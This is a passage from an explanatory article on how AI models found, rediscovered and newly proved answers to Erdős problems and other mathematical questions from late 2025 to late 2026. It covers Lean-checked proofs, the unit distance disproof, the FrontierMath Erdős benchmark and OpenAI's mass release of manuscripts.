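These low rates are not directly comparable with the successes reported in October 2025. The chatbots got no credit for finding the right theorem if they gave the wrong theorem number, and many of the targets were minor lemmas deep inside a paper. Most of the queries came from algebraic geometry, analysis and partial differential equations, whereas most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. Newer models have also replaced both chatbots. But Alexander and colleagues knew that every answer existed, so they could count the misses, which Sawhney and Sellke could not. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes another such search engine, gives one reason for so many misses: a theorem is often hard to interpret without definitions and results from elsewhere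 in its paper.

Even imperfect literature searches can find many existing answers. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a large AI run on open questions taken from papers on Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. The run produced 126 full solutions. It also found 140 questions that the literature had already answered and 116 whose answers followed from published results, together about twice the number it solved. The searches were not exhaustive, so some of the 126 may turn out to be rediscoveries.

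## From finding papers to new proofs, late 2025 to December 2026

### Problems 848, 333 and 728

Problem 848 is about sets of whole numbers up to N in which, for any members a and b, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50, so ab + 1 is always a multiple of 25. Erdős asked whether any such set can be larger. In the autumn of 2025 Sawhney and Sellke proved that none can be when N is large enough, using an idea from GPT-5 and earlier suggestions from Bloom's site. The proof was new, but because it had so many contributors, it could not show whether a language model could solve an Erdős problem alone.

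That December, Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price, both in their early twenties, tested GPT-5.2 on batches of open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. To check the results, Price pasted each solution into a fresh chat, asked for criticism, and repeated this until the proof seemed to work.

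Barreto and Price's first apparent success was Problem 333, which Erdős had already solved in 1977. When Barreto announced it at Christmas, he wrote that, as far as they knew, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved entirely by itself before any human had.

The next candidate, Problem 728, held up better. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. For a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the gap is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. For a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, the gap is also 2, but the division leaves a remainder. The AI proof shows that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both close to n/2.

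Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, turns the computer-checked proof into ordinary mathematics. Set b = m, a = m + k and n = 2m, so that the gap is k. The condition then becomes

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \;\Big|\; \binom{2m}{m}$$

Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides the right-hand side equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and k = 2, the left-hand side is 10 = 2 × 5. Adding 3 to itself produces two carries in base 2 and one in base 5, so both primes divide the right-hand side, which is 20. For m = 4 and k = 2, the left-hand side is 15 = 3 × 5, but adding 4 to itself produces no carries in base 3, so 3 does not divide the right-hand side, which is 70.

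The goal is therefore to find an m that has plenty of carries in every small prime base, and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Counting the unsuitable numbers shows that, when M is large, there are too few to fill the range from M to 2M, so a suitable m must exist.

GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to turn it into a proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. A successful check shows that the theorem is correct as written in Lean, but not that it is what Erdős meant to ask or that nobody has proved it before.

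Problem 728 was vaguely worded, and Barreto's first Lean proof, announced on 4 January 2026, settled only one reading of it. Users of the site agreed that this was a partial result. On 5 January he asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the reading that users had chosen, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that too. Some users thought the model had relied on a human's observation, but Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao vouched for him. KoishiChan, a user who had often traced supposedly new AI solutions to earlier papers, then searched the literature and found no earlier solution.

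The method was less new than the result, and Sothanaphan notes that it resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. When asked about it on 11 January, Pomerance replied that he should be able to get a similar theorem by modifying a 2015 paper of his and using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He soon wrote this up. By then AI systems had also solved Problems 729 and 401, and users noticed that variations on the argument for 728 would settle both. Roughly one idea was therefore enough to solve all three problems, and an expert could probably have supplied it if someone had asked him earlier.

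### What Google DeepMind counted

Barreto also co-wrote the study by Feng and colleagues that tested Gemini on the whole list of 700 open problems. The abstract of the version dated 5 February 2026 reports 13 problems, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine reports four and nine. The February revision had moved Problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries, and one more such move would produce Quanta's figures.

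Even five new solutions out of 700 is only 0.7 per cent. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI. A language model may learn a proof during training and later reproduce it without citing the source, so the user thinks it is new. GPT-5's proof about graphs and cliques, which matched Alon's, may have been an example, although two people can arrive at the same short argument independently. Tao's public record of AI work on the Erdős problems accounts for this by separating solutions with no known precedent from those for which somebody later found one, and from literature searches.

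In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent worked in Lean, so the proofs were correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of which covered only part of a problem or a variant of it. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems. Four of these were unambiguously solved, and Bloom's site also marks a fifth, Problem 741, as solved, though the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two, Problems 12 and 138, remained open.

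Until that month, hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models had produced most of the new results, which surprised Bloom. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so Barreto helps him find people who can. In May 2026 the two published a solution to Problem 1196 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, and the solution was one of their more significant results.

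Other users were less careful. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI had written and checked. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture behind the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

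Erdős improved on this in 1946 by rescaling the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If you shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, you get about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still, and for large n this method gives

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this is unavoidable, so that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

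The model found arrangements that do, for infinitely many n. Its proof didn't specify an exponent, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that the exponent can be 1.014. The extra factor of n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10^100, but any fixed power of n is enough to refute the conjecture. The full problem remains unsolved, because the best proven upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

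The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at the same distance. It then showed that suitable systems exist, using a theory well known to algebraic number theorists. Nobody had successfully applied these tools to the problem before.

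A forgotten solution was much less likely here than for Problem 333, because so many specialists would hardly all have missed a published one. Alon wrote that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that he had heard Erdős mention it in several lectures.

OpenAI also handled the announcement very differently from Weil's post seven months earlier. It released the proof, which outside mathematicians had checked, and nine of them contributed to a companion paper with a simpler version of the argument and comments on its importance. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction intimidating. (He announced in July, on the day he received the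 Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia to work for OpenAI.)

Bloom, who had rebuked the company in October, was among the nine. He asked whether mathematicians had learned anything new about the problem from the proof and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory was far more useful for such questions than they had suspected. Later work supported his view. Within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The version for whole numbers remained open.

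The achievement was real, but it was little evidence of how often such a model succeeds. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one it solved. OpenAI also published success rates for repeated attempts at the unit distance problem, but those don't measure how well the model does on a problem chosen in advance.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Tao took up this complaint in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also often did not disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. Outsiders could not tell how much mathematicians had helped the models, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

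Bloom and Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, responded with a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom had previously criticised using his whole list as a benchmark, because its problems are so uneven. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He made exceptions for the unit distance problem and for Problems 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields.

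For the benchmark he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open. Each had to be interesting enough that a human who settled it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. Two older OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

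Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five:

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if removing very few links makes any finite part of it two-colourable, however slowly "very few" grows? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
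| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from any n whole numbers together have many more than log n different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every graph with more than a certain number of links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can every fraction from 1 up to 2 describe how fast the largest number of links grows in graphs that avoid some fixed two-colourable graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

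Problem 1 was probably the oldest open problem on the list. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The obvious example is the powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and its largest number is smaller. Mathematicians had found large sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős believed that the multiple of 2ⁿ could not get arbitrarily close to zero. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can, although its proof doesn't show how large n must be to reach a given multiple.

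Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on computing across all its runs to get these five solutions. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. No company had published a comparable record for its own best-known results.

Still, a low score can reflect trouble with Lean as well as with mathematics. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the original proof could cite. A model that found this proof would almost certainly have used up its budget before finishing the Lean version.

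Adamczewski and Bloom don't claim to have solved the problem of judging novelty either. Choosing open problems ensures that no known paper contains the full answer, but a small change to an existing method may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Experts still need time to judge whether a proof contains a significant new idea. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 amounted to three distinct arguments.

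### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 problems from across mathematics. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

This time the company disclosed how many problems it had given the model, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports as about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100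 to $1,000.

These disclosures addressed some of Tao's complaints, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders could not see what OpenAI had given the model along with the question.

Checking so many results took a lot of work. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but someone still had to confirm that the Lean statements matched the original questions, as with Problem 728.

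That was easy for one of the most important results, which limits where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero. This function is closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. By contrast, the 62-page solution to another famous problem, about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relied on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would have undermined it.

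The zeta result was soon out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The October release also contained solutions to many of the Erdős problems that Bloom had picked out as especially hard. By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős as solved, including the five from Epoch's own runs. The page includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so the 17 are not a benchmark score of 25 per cent. But all 68 had been open in August, when Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.
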